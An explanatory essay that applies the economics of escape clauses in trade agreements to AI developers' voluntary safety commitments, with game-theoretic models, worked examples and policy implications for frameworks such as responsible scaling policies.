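# Escape Clauses in AI Safety Commitments

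## What an escape clause is and why AI commitments raise the question

An escape clause is a provision that lets a party to an agreement temporarily suspend an obligation, under stated conditions, without leaving the agreement. Trade treaties have had such clauses since the 1940s. More recently, some companies that build the most capable AI systems have included similar provisions in their safety commitments.

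Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that could walk a novice through making a biological weapon until it has protections that reliably keep users from getting such help. Its newest model can do this, but the protections need another four months of work. Then a rival releases a comparable model without such protections. The developer loses customers every week it waits. It can also argue, with some justification, that waiting no longer protects anybody, because a would-be attacker can use the rival's model.

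The developer can keep its promise or depart from it in one of four ways.

| Course | What the developer does | What becomes of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Holds the model back until the protections work | It stands |
| Suspend | Uses an escape clause to release the model for a stated period, on the clause's conditions | It stands, and binds again when the period ends |
| Amend | Rewrites the promise so that it no longer forbids the release | A different promise replaces it for good |
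| Withdraw | Gives up the whole commitment, usually after a notice period | It ends |
| Breach | Releases the model while the promise still forbids it, and keeps quiet | It stands on paper, broken |

The entry for suspension follows the trade literature. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines an escape clause as any provision that allows a country to suspend its concessions "without violating or abrogating the terms of the agreement".

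An escape clause is easily confused with an exception, which excludes a case from the promise from the start. If the developer had promised to withhold such models from everyone except vetted government laboratories, it could give a model to one of those laboratories without suspending the promise. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that underlies the present trade rules, has both an escape clause and an exception for national security.

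Suspension, amendment, withdrawal and breach look the same to outsiders on the day of a release, because in each case the developer has put an unprotected model on the market. They differ in what the developer had written beforehand and in what it must now disclose and do. Game theorists call it defection when a party departs from a commitment for its own gain without meeting the agreed conditions. A quiet breach is the clearest example, but a developer can achieve the same result without violating its policy's wording by rushing through an amendment the week before a release.

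Amendment is also the way out that developers have used most openly. METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, identifies planned updates as a common feature of company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Many revisions are harmless or make a policy stricter, so the timing of a revision proves little by itself. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as its model Astra neared a critical threshold for hacking ability, but it was also adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

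### What developers have promised, and to whom

Most of these promises appear in a safety framework, a published policy on how a developer will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

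The core of a framework is usually an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the source of the novice weapon-maker case above, gives the form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger protections. Nobody can directly test the threshold in the novice case, since that would mean having novices make and release a weapon. Developers use easier proxies, such as expert questions in biology, and some set the trigger a little below the level they fear. OpenAI reached a threshold in September 2026, when it concluded that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems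 without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designates it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger protections.

Most of these promises are voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has no provision for suspending that promise or withdrawing from it. It does allow the companies' approaches to "evolve", provided they explain the changes in public. A right to amend without a right to escape is roughly the reverse of what a trade lawyer would expect. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is softer still. It is a single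 page that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

Some duties have legal force. According to Williams and Freund, California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act build on company frameworks. SB-53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The developer still writes the framework, including any escape clause. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its statutory obligations, so the RSP remains largely voluntary.

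### Why keeping the promise is hard

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of why a developer that sincerely wants strong protections may still hesitate to keep its word. Two developers can each adopt protections (cooperate) or skip them (defect). Skipping them gets a developer to market first if its rival adopts them, and keeps it from falling behind if its rival skips them too. Each therefore does better by skipping, whatever the other does. But when both skip, both end up worse off than if both had adopted protections, because neither has gained on the other and the world has two dangerous models in it.

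In a repeated game, unlike one played only once, a player who defects today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose a developer gains 10 units by defecting but then loses 2 units a month because its rival stops cooperating. Five months of lost cooperation cancel the gain. The developer will therefore keep its word if it expects the arrangement to last for years, but not if it expects the arrangement to collapse within a few months anyway.

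Suppose a funding round about to fail, or the rival's release in the opening case, raises the one-time gain to 60 for a single month. It would take thirty months of lost cooperation to outweigh that gain, so the developer may defect even though it would much rather the arrangement survived. Rosendorff and Milner describe the equivalent in trade, where domestic pressure forces leaders to protect an industry against their own wishes, using the political scientist Robert Putnam's term "involuntary defection". The other side could respond by never cooperating again, but then both would lose years of benefit over one bad month. It could instead overlook the defection, but that would show that defecting carries no penalty. An escape clause offers a third option, which Rosendorff and Milner work out in a formal model. The party in trouble accepts an agreed penalty, keeps its reputation and resumes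 cooperating, and the others tolerate the lapse because they may need the same way out themselves.

This picture fits AI imperfectly. The claim that repeated dealings make cooperation possible has a solid mathematical basis, known as the Folk theorem. But *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) warns that cooperation becomes fragile when there are many players, when the future is uncertain, or when nobody can see clearly what the others are doing. Frontier AI has all of these problems. The paper also sets aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones, which is hard to justify for AI. A company that thinks a few months' lead will settle the whole contest doesn't expect a next round, so the prospect of future cooperation will hardly restrain it.

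A more basic difference is that both players in the model belong to the arrangement, while the rival in the opening case may have promised nothing. If so, the rival has not broken a commitment, and the developer gets no restraint in return for its own. A company framework is mostly a promise to the public, employees and governments, none of whom can respond to a lapse by releasing an AI model of their own.

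In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out three steps for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, but left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies and governments. Competition explains much of this difference. Any leading company could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but rivalry drives much of the progress, so the industry's proposals depend on other companies joining in, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

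Still, the dilemma can be overstated. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that restraint also brings rewards: recruits choose the more careful company and tell its rivals why, and the rivals start to copy it. If so, a company that cooperates alone loses less than the simple game implies. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring rather than figures, however, and the argument flatters the company he runs. Six weeks is also a fairly small sacrifice. It shows that a leading developer will accept some delay to be careful while its rivals carry on, but not how much it would accept.

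### Too rigid or too loose

Anyone who drafts a safety promise therefore faces a dilemma. A promise with no way out may not survive the first severe shock, but one with an easy way out may never bind at all. Rosendorff and Milner argue that countries abandon an agreement under pressure when escape costs too much, and that when it costs too little, they escape so often that the agreement secures little cooperation.

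There is decent evidence that many commitments are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by at least one of its peers would have scored 54%, so the vagueness is at least partly a choice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth", with some still lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. A developer hardly needs an escape clause for a commitment this vague, because it can do as it likes and say that it complied.

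Rigid promises are harder to document because there have been so few. The closest example is Anthropic's promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the policy's existing escape clause, or openly drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, because using the clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its model added little risk, whether or not that was true.

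But this was not a clean test of rigidity, because the promise had an escape clause in a footnote. Many readers took the promise as binding, and Anthropic, on Williams and Freund's account, did not correct them. Its reputation therefore suffered as it would have under a rigid promise, even though the promise was conditional in practice. The case does show how a strict promise can fail without anyone breaking it, because a developer with no acceptable way out is under pressure to judge the threshold in its own favor. Crossing a threshold would have required very costly protections or a pause, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had crossed. Anthropic said the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the threshold, and that this was one of its reasons for the change.

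### When an escape is legitimate

A workable test has four parts. The party must have set the conditions before it needed them. It must show others that those conditions have been met. It must suspend only as much of the promise as the trouble requires, and only for as long as the trouble requires. It must also give up something it would rather keep.

The developer in the opening case would pass if its framework had named in advance the kind of rival release that counts, and if it then showed the evidence to someone outside the company, released the model for a limited time, say ninety days, with every protection it had ready, and accepted a real burden, such as publishing its own estimate of the added danger. If any one of these is missing, a dishonest developer can exploit the rest. Without conditions fixed in advance, it can write them to fit whatever it wants to do. If nobody else sees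 the evidence, it can invent the emergency. If the suspension has no end date, it in effect amends the commitment, and if suspending carries no burden, the developer will do it habitually.

Actual drafting has tended to fall short of this. The Carnegie Endowment's primer suggests that early voluntary commitments could let a developer stop adhering if someone outside them is close to building more capable models. This sets a condition in advance, though the developer judges what counts as "close". The provision reads more like a right to withdraw, because it includes no duty to show anyone evidence, no limit on which commitments lapse or for how long, and no penalty for using it.

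The primer's notes also quote fuller wording from METR that does much better. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, then seek the US government's views. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe and that it should be held accountable for continuing. Few companies would want to make that admission, so requiring it is a real deterrent. However, the wording sets no end date.

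An end date is also less effective for AI than for trade. Imports can resume once a temporary tariff expires. When a suspension of this kind expires, the developer can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but users keep what they learned from it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot take them back. For such a release, the escape clause has to rely mostly on its limit on scope, where a trade agreement could rely on a time limit.

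## How the price of escape affects cooperation

The price of using an escape clause can be too low or too high, and the formal model in Rosendorff and Milner makes it possible to calculate the range in between. In the model's first stage, two governments bargain over the price of an escape. In the second, they set tariffs in each period under the price they agreed. The tariff stage is easier to explain first, because the governments need to know how a price will affect tariffs before they can bargain sensibly over it.

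### Without a clause

Each government cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and the profits of its own firm. It weights those profits by γ (gamma), which represents the firm's political influence. In each period it receives one of four payoffs, depending on what both governments do. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent for two AI developers that have promised each other to hold back unprotected models.

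| Payoff | In trade | Between two AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| D, defecting alone | It raises tariffs while its partner keeps them low | It releases while its rival holds back |
| P, cooperation | Both keep tariffs low | Both hold back |
| N, mutual defection | Both raise tariffs | Both release |
| S, the "sucker's payoff" | It keeps tariffs low while its partner raises them | It holds back while its rival releases |

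Each side ranks its payoffs D > P > N > S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Rosendorff and Milner add a shock by drawing γ at random each period, separately for each country. A government sees its own γ but not its partner's, and neither can predict later values. For instance, a jump in foreign competition or a change in campaign finance rules can suddenly make a firm far more influential. The temptation to defect, B, rises with γ and equals D − P, the amount a government would gain this period by defecting on a partner that cooperates.

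With no clause, only a threat holds the deal together. If either side ever defects, the other defects in every period from then on, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. Defecting therefore costs P − N in every later period. Future payoffs count for less than present ones, by a discount factor δ (delta) for each period of waiting, so the whole threat is worth (P − N) × δ/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation survives every shock only if the largest possible temptation is smaller than that. Solved for δ, the condition is:

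δ > max B / (P − N + max B)

This condition is hard to meet because it depends on the maximum. An agreement that is safe in 99 periods out of 100 still ends in the remaining one, and under a grim trigger cooperation never resumes.

### With a clause

The clause gives each government a third move. It can raise tariffs as a defector would, pay a price k, and return to cooperating in the next period without retaliation. In the period when it uses the clause, the government earns D − k. Its partner earns S, as if the government had cheated, and receives none of k.

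In Rosendorff and Milner's solution, both sides follow a rule with three parts, for as long as nobody has defected without paying:

- Comply if the temptation is smaller than the price.
- Escape and pay if the temptation is at least as large as the price and the price is no higher than a ceiling, K.
- Defect, and so end the agreement, if the temptation and the price are both above K.

K is the price at which a party is indifferent between paying to escape and defecting for good. Both options bring the same immediate gain, so K equals the value of future cooperation, however large that gain is. Even an enormous shock therefore doesn't have to end the agreement. The agreement ends when a party is under pressure and the price of escape is higher than K.

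A party pays for an escape because the others will treat an unpaid one as defection. An international body therefore doesn't have to collect the payment, only check that it was made and tell everyone. Real trade rules also require a party to prove that it was in trouble. This proof is unnecessary in the model because a party with only a small temptation to escape won't find the price worth paying.

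### A worked example

Suppose two developers each receive 10 per period if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. The discount factor is 0.9, so 10 next period is worth 9 today. In nine periods out of ten, a developer would gain 1 by breaking its commitment. In the tenth, for example when a funding round is about to fail, it would gain 40. Whenever one developer releases an unprotected model, the other loses 12 in that period.

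Without an escape clause, a developer that defects loses 4 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, those losses total 36 (4 × 9), which is less than the 40 it gains by defecting in a severe shock, so the first severe shock ends the agreement. Each period has a 19% chance of a severe shock to at least one of the two developers. The agreement therefore lasts about five periods on average and has only a 12% chance of surviving ten. Slightly more patient developers would keep cooperating, since the condition above requires a discount factor of at least 40/44, or about 0.91.

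Now add a clause. An average period pays 10, plus 4 from a developer's own escapes (a tenth of 40), minus 1.2 for its partner's escapes (a tenth of 12), minus a tenth of the price. That makes 12.8 − 0.1k, against 6 under mutual defection. From the next period on, staying in is therefore worth 9 × (6.8 − 0.1k), or 61.2 − 0.9k. A developer in trouble will pay as long as k is no more than this, which is true up to a price of about 32. At the other end, the price has to be above 1, or the everyday temptation will be worth giving in to. So any price from just above 1 to about 32 works. (The sum treats the one period in a hundred when both escape as if the gains and losses simply added up. If both instead got the mutual-defection payoff of 6, less the price, the ceiling would be about 31.)

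The last column of the table shows the discounted sum of each developer's present and future payoffs. For comparison, having no agreement is worth 60, and perfect compliance forever would be worth 100.

| Price of escape | In an ordinary period | In a severe shock | Worth to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Escapes | Escapes | 55 |
| 12 | Complies | Pays and escapes | 116 |
| 30 | Complies | Pays and escapes | 98 |
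| 50, or no clause | Complies | Defects, ending the deal | About 85 |

At a price of 0.5, both developers always escape, because even the ordinary temptation of 1 exceeds the price. Each gets the mutual-defection payoff of 6 minus the 0.5 it keeps paying, so both would have done better not to sign. Rosendorff and Milner class agreements with a low price as stable, arguing that nobody ever needs to leave. That is hard to accept when the price is this low, because a developer that stopped paying would lose nothing, since its partner is releasing everything anyway.

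At a price of 50, the clause has no effect, because a developer would gain only 40 by using it. Prices between the ceiling and 40 also fail, but less obviously. At 35, a developer in trouble would do 5 better by escaping than by complying. But staying in the agreement is worth only 29.7 to it at that price, less than the 35 it saves by defecting instead of paying to escape, so it defects.

Within the workable range, the clause with the lower price does better, 116 against 98, because in the model the escaping party gives up the price, k, and nobody receives it. If the developer paid k to its partner, the payments would cancel out on average. Staying in would then be worth 61.2 at any price, and the clause would work at prices up to 40. A clause can therefore support a higher price when the payment goes to the partner than when it is lost, which matters when choosing what an AI developer should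 give up.

The example fits two general results that Rosendorff and Milner prove. First, there is always some price at which an agreement with an escape clause is at least as good for both sides as one without. Second, parties use the clause less often as the price rises. Because the example has only two sizes of temptation, the second effect appears as a single drop, from constant escapes to one period in ten. With a continuous range of temptations, each rise in the price would prevent a few more escapes.

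### Promising more because escape is possible

In the bargaining stage, the two governments choose the price. They are identical, so they pick the price that makes the agreement worth most to both, or K if that price is above K.

A clause may also change how much the parties promise. Sykes (1991) argued this in *Protectionism as a "Safeguard"*, a decade before Rosendorff and Milner, who quote the argument at length. Officials who negotiate a tariff cut can't foresee its political consequences. If they can never reverse a cut, they will refuse some that would probably have turned out well, for fear of the few that would turn out terribly.

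Suppose a tariff cut is worth 3 to officials in an ordinary year, but in one year out of ten imports surge and they lose 40 by keeping the cut. They would lose 1.3 a year on average from an irrevocable cut, so they refuse it. If they can suspend the cut in the bad year and lose only 12, they gain 1.5 a year on average, so they agree. Their trading partner then gets low tariffs nine years out of ten instead of never.

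By the same reasoning, an AI developer might accept a precise numerical threshold if it came with an escape clause that carried a penalty, but insist on vague wording if there were no way out. A precise threshold would be an improvement, since many frameworks are too vague to check.

Sykes (2004) acknowledges in *The Persistent Puzzles of Safeguards* that whether the extra promises are worth the later suspensions is an empirical question, and he takes no position on it. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) remark in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* that scholars had often applied the claim to world trade but had produced little evidence on it.

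Rosendorff and Milner also claim that an escape clause makes agreements easier to reach. They are responding to the political scientist James Fearon, who pointed out that parties fight harder over the terms of a longer agreement because they will be bound by them for longer. A party that can escape now and then is less bound by the original terms, so it has less reason to hold out for better ones. This is plausible, but they prove only that a clause allows cooperation at discount factors where the grim trigger alone would fail. The two governments in their model are identical and have no terms to fight over, so the claim about bargaining rests on an argument from outside the model.

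### Why the price should match the harm

In the example, a clause priced at 12 is worth 116, more than perfect compliance, because in a severe shock the escaping developer gains 40 while its partner loses 12. If the developer complied instead, the two together would be 28 worse off.

Lawyers call it efficient breach when a party breaks a contract because keeping it would cost that party more than it would benefit the other. *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System* (Schwartz and Sykes, 2002) takes the idea from private contracts. The people who draw up a contract can't foresee everything, so such cases sometimes arise. Courts deal with them by awarding expectation damages, which leave the other side as well off as if the contract had been kept. A party that must pay for exactly the harm it causes will break the contract only when it gains more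 than the other side loses.

In the example, this points to a price of 12. A developer with a temptation of 8 would then comply, and one with a temptation of 15 would escape. At a price of 5, the developer tempted by 8 would also escape, and the pair would lose 4 overall. At a price of 20, the developer tempted by 15 would comply, and the pair would miss a gain of 3. A higher price therefore isn't automatically safer, at least if only the two developers' interests count.

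Schwartz and Sykes see the same logic in the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over the GATT system in 1995. When a member breaks a trade rule and refuses to comply, the injured country may withdraw only concessions "substantially equivalent" to the harm. After the European Union lost a case over its tariff preferences for certain countries' bananas, it refused to drop the preferences. The United States proposed large sanctions and argued that they didn't need to match the damage precisely. The arbitrators rejected this argument and refused to allow punitive sanctions. Posner and Sykes (2011), in *Efficient Breach of International Law*, extend the principle to international law in general, arguing that a violator should bear the costs it imposes on other nations and no more.

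The main alternative to setting a price for escape is to require the other side's consent. Lawyers call this a property rule, while a liability rule lets a party pay and go ahead without consent. When consent is required, nobody needs to measure the harm, because the injured party names its own price. But the WTO had 144 members when Schwartz and Sykes wrote, and each could have held out for a large share of the gain. Maggi and Staiger (2011), in *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation*, find that paying works better when there is great uncertainty about how much the parties will gain from free trade, and that consent works better when there is little. The benefits of restraint in AI are uncertain, which favors a price. But an agreement between two or three developers would have less of a holdout problem than a trade agreement, which makes consent more practical.

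Some dispute that a party may pay compensation instead of complying. The trade lawyer John Jackson held that a WTO member must comply with a ruling against it even if it pays compensation, and Schwartz and Sykes concede that the treaty text gives his view reasonable support. The disagreement matters for AI safety commitments because a company that sees the price of escape as a fee has no reason to regret paying it.

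For AI, a bigger problem is whose gains and losses the calculation counts. Schwartz and Sykes measure them in political support for the officials who signed, including votes, campaign contributions and even graft. An escape that is efficient in this sense benefits the officials but may harm the public. Suppose each release in the example also does 30 worth of harm to people outside the agreement. The total harm is then 42, more than the 40 the developer gains, so no escape is worth having. Both developers would still welcome a clause priced at 12, and left to themselves they will set the price by the harm they do to each other.

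### Punishment as a price

Before Rosendorff and Milner, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke used the same kind of uncertainty to explain why treaties are less ambitious than they could be. Their 1995 account has no escape clause. Instead, the parties punish a defector for a limited number of periods and then resume cooperating. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom restate the point that leaders choose penalties high enough to prevent constant defection, but low enough that they can still defect when they badly need to.

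A short punishment thus acts as a price for defecting. In the example, a defector would lose about 15 in all from five periods of suspended cooperation, well within the workable range. But its partner would lose the same amount, on top of the 12 it had already lost. Under an escape clause, only the party that escapes pays, which is a large part of the clause's appeal.

Downs and colleagues also show why a mild penalty may not be enough for an ambitious promise. In their illustration, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the threat has to grow too. Even punishment that lasts forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%. Lockwood and Zissimos (2002), in *Trade Agreements with Limited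 Punishments*, similarly find that the parties can never reach free trade if the injured side may only withdraw equivalent concessions, as WTO rules provide.

This seems to contradict the case for a price that merely matches the harm. Rosendorff and Milner's design avoids most of the conflict by using two penalties. A party that escapes openly pays the moderate price, while one that defects without paying loses the whole agreement. In the example, a developer pays 12 because it would lose about 50 in cooperation if it refused. If the penalty for refusing were also 12, the developer would have no reason to pay openly. A safety commitment with a modest escape price therefore needs a severe penalty for anyone who escapes without paying, and the voluntary company frameworks mostly lack one.

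### Where AI departs from the model

The calculations so far assume two identical parties. Rosendorff and Milner leave unequal parties to later research, but they expect a country that absorbs shocks easily to want a higher price of escape, and a country that gives in easily to special interests to want a lower one. AI developers are very unequal. Some have large, steady profits from other products, while others depend on the next funding round.

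Suppose one of the two developers in the example suffers a severe shock in three periods out of ten instead of one. The steadier developer now loses 12 three times as often, so the agreement is worth less to it, and the highest price it would pay to stay in falls from about 32 to about 21. A price of 25, which would have worked for two identical developers, now fails because the steadier developer would leave at its own first severe shock rather than pay.

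Rivals also have to be able to see that a developer has paid the price of escape, and some forms of payment are easier to see than others. Anyone can see that a developer has published its own estimate of the danger or put money into an outside account. Only the developer can easily tell whether it has really moved researchers onto safety work or slowed an internal project. The admission of danger that METR's wording requires falls in between, because a rival might never hear of it. A rival that sees the unprotected release but not the payment would, under the three-part rule, treat the release as defection and end the agreement, even though the developer had paid in full.

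The escape itself may also be hard to detect, for instance if a company uses a dangerous model only internally. Suppose a secret breach is either discovered at once or never. At a price of 20, staying in the agreement is worth about 43 to a developer in the example, so the developer will pay rather than breach secretly only if its chance of getting caught is at least 46%. At a price of 12, the agreement is worth about 50, and a 24% chance is enough. This is an argument for a lower price where outsiders can see little of what companies do, since a high price encourages developers to escape secretly instead of paying.

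Rosendorff and Milner assume for simplicity that shocks hit each party independently, and they say their main result doesn't depend on this assumption. Shocks to AI developers may not be independent, because one developer's release can put all the others under pressure at once.

They also claim that a clause makes cooperation possible at any discount factor. As parties care less about the future, the ceiling on the price falls, and the price can be lowered with it. In the example, though, lowering the price soon stops helping. At a discount factor of 0.5, the ceiling is about 6, half the harm that an escape does. Below about 0.13, the ceiling drops under 1, and parties would escape constantly at any price they were willing to pay. No price will keep a company cooperating if it expects the AI race to be over within a year or so, unless someone outside the agreement can make it pay.

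The model's assumption that the harm stops when the escape ends is probably the one that fits AI worst. In the model, the partner gets S for one period and then everything returns to normal, which doesn't happen once a developer has published an AI model's weights. Suppose an escape in the example harms the partner by 12 at once and by 4 in every later period. The later harm has a present value of 36, so the total harm is 48, which exceeds the gain of 40. If the price matched the harm, nobody would use the clause, and at any price developers would pay, each escape would do more harm than good. For releases of this kind, efficient breach therefore supports having no escape clause.

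## Showing that an escape is justified

The party that wants to escape knows its own need better than anyone else does, and it gains by exaggerating that need. When a developer reports that its next funding round will fail unless it releases a model early, rivals and regulators may well see that money is tight, but they can't see how tight, or whether the company could have borrowed enough to avoid the early release. Economists call what only the developer knows private information. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, point out that the problem arises even when everyone can see that a party is under pressure, if nobody else can verify how strong the pressure is.

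Requiring payment to use the clause, as in Rosendorff and Milner's model, screens out weak claims, but it works less well when the parties differ greatly in wealth or can hide whether they have paid. An agreement can also discourage false claims by limiting how often a party can use the clause or by requiring checks on the claims.

### Why a free escape clause changes nothing

Bagwell and Staiger model two governments that sign a trade agreement before either knows what pressures it will face. In each later period, each government privately learns how hard its industries are pushing for protection, then sets its tariff. The agreement caps tariffs, as WTO agreements do, so a government may always charge less. An escape clause adds a second, higher cap for exceptional times.

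Suppose the tariff ceiling is 10% in normal times and 20% in emergencies. A government that wants a 15% tariff in a normal year declares an emergency and charges 15%. Every government that wants more than 10% does the same, and the 10% ceiling never constrained those that want less, so it has no effect. Bagwell and Staiger prove that if governments give up nothing by using the clause, no pair of ceilings can do better than the best single ceiling. A safety framework has the same weakness if it sets a strict limit for normal times and a loose one for emergencies that the developer declares for itself, because only the loose limit constrains the developer.

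Threatening to end the agreement deters only cheating that others can recognize. A government that charges 25% has plainly broken its word, but others can't distinguish one that charges 15% on a false claim of emergency from one with a real emergency. So the clause itself has to make false claims unattractive.

It could do so by requiring an escaping government to charge exactly 20%. A government that would prefer 12% may then decide to stay at 10% rather than go up to 20%. Alternatively, the government could pay its trading partner an amount that rises with the need it claims, whereas Rosendorff and Milner considered only a flat price. Bagwell and Staiger show that, with the right schedule of payments, sufficiently patient governments can reach the tariffs that are jointly best for them.

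### Limiting how often a party may escape

Under Bagwell and Staiger's other method, which requires no payment, a government that uses the clause in one period cannot use it in the next. They took the idea from a WTO rule under which a government that has protected an industry for some years must wait just as long before protecting it again.

Using the clause now means not having it next period, when the need may be greater. Let V be what the agreement is worth next period to a party that is free to use the clause, and V′ what it is worth to a party that is barred. A party escapes only if:

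gain from escaping now > δ × (V − V′)

The right-hand side, discounted by δ as before, acts as a price, although nobody pays it to anybody.

For the two developers in the earlier worked example, who gain 1 by escaping in an ordinary period and 40 in a severe shock, a one-period bar deters escape as much as a price p of about 3.3. This p solves p = 0.9 × 0.1 × (40 − p), where the right side is the discounted chance of a severe shock next period times the net gain from being able to escape then. Both developers will therefore use the clause for a gain of 40 but not for a gain of 1. The agreement is worth about 126 to each of them, compared with 116 under a price of 12 that nobody receives, because the only loss from the bar is an occasional chance to escape twice in a row.

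The longer the bar, the more a developer loses by escaping. With a bar of six periods, it loses about 12, which matches the harm its escape does to the other developer. But the agreement is then worth only about 120, because each developer has to get through more of its severe shocks without escaping. Once the bar reaches about nine periods, a developer that suffers a second severe shock soon after the first does better by defecting for good than by waiting for the bar to end.

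Bagwell and Staiger prove a narrower result than this example suggests. They show a gain when the emergency ceiling is only slightly above the ordinary one, the governments are patient, and need is spread roughly evenly over its range. They also assume that pressure in one period is independent of pressure in the last, which seems wrong for AI. A developer that has fallen behind a rival in March is probably still behind in June, and the bar would stop it while its need was just as real. The WTO's bar applies industry by industry, but if an AI clause's bar applied model by model, it would hardly constrain a developer that released a new model every few months.

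### A free allowance with checked escapes above it

Rationing works without anyone learning whether a claim is true. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, assume that others can find out through costly verification, which may require money, time or some loss of secrecy. In trade, a government that wants to escape has to investigate and show that imports have injured an industry, which is slow, expensive and likely to cause a dispute.

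Their agreement has a cap. Below it, a government may set any tariff without explaining itself. To go above it, the government must let others verify its need, and it then gets the tariff that is best for both countries together given that need, which is generally lower than the one it would have picked. If θ (theta) is the true need, W the two countries' joint welfare and c the cost of a check, checking begins at the level of need θ* where:

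W(best joint tariff, θ*) − c = W(cap, θ*)

Below θ*, a check costs more than it is worth. The importing government would still want to use the checked route in some of these cases, because it ignores the harm its tariffs do abroad. The agreement therefore has to reject some honest claims because they are too small. Beshkar and Bond compare this to the WTO's requirement that an injury be "serious".

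In the model, the harm to others is the gap between the tariff a government would choose by itself and the tariff that is best for both countries. Suppose a government values a dollar of its industry's profit at $1.20 and the exporters have a middling cost advantage. The tariff that is best for both countries is then about 11%. A country with a tenth of the combined market would choose about 14%. One with four-tenths would choose 20%, because a large importer can push down world prices at the exporters' expense.

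A simplified version with an AI developer shows how the best mix shifts. Suppose the justified length of a suspension of the developer's commitment is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 days. Left alone, the developer would always take the same number of extra days, because part of the harm falls on others. The loss to everyone grows with the square of the error in days, and a check causes the same loss as an error of a given size.

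| Days too many, if unchecked | Cost of a check, as an error in days | Best free allowance | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 days | When the developer can justify more than 20 days |
| 20 | 30 | 80 days | Never |
| 40 | 30 | 30 days | When the developer can justify more than 60 days |

When a check is less of a burden than the developer's usual excess, the best design gives the developer a short allowance without proof and requires proof for nearly everything beyond it. In the top row, a developer with a good case for 15 days still gets only ten, because a check would be a greater burden than the five-day error it would correct. When a check is more of a burden than the usual excess, it is better to tolerate the excess and set a generous cap.

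The best design here switches from one approach to the other. Beshkar and Bond find the same switch when shocks are evenly distributed and the tariff a government wants gets closer to the best joint tariff as its need grows. Under those conditions, the best agreement either leaves governments room to choose tariffs below the cap or lets them exceed it after a check, never both. Otherwise the two can coexist. Cheaper checks never justify a higher cap. When tariffs do more harm to other countries, the cap should be lower and checked escapes more frequent, at least for countries that make up less than half of the combined market.

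WTO data broadly fit the theory. In 2007, 54% of product lines across 106 members had free room below the cap, but these lines accounted for only 22% of imports by value. Beshkar and Bond also compare products for which the importing country has little power over world prices with products for which it has a lot. From the first group to the second, the chance of free room falls from 81% to 67% on one measure of that power and from 89% to 59% on another. The chance that the country has ever used the escape clause for the product rises from 0.2% to 0.7% on the first measure and from 0.05% to 1% on the second. This rise fits the theory, but escapes are so rare that the evidence on them rests on few cases. Large importers may also use the clause more because they have more staff to run investigations, though the comparison controls for whether a country is developed.

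For AI, the analysis implies that developers whose models could do the most damage to outsiders should get the least discretion and the most checking. Giving every company the same allowance would be too strict for some and much too loose for others.

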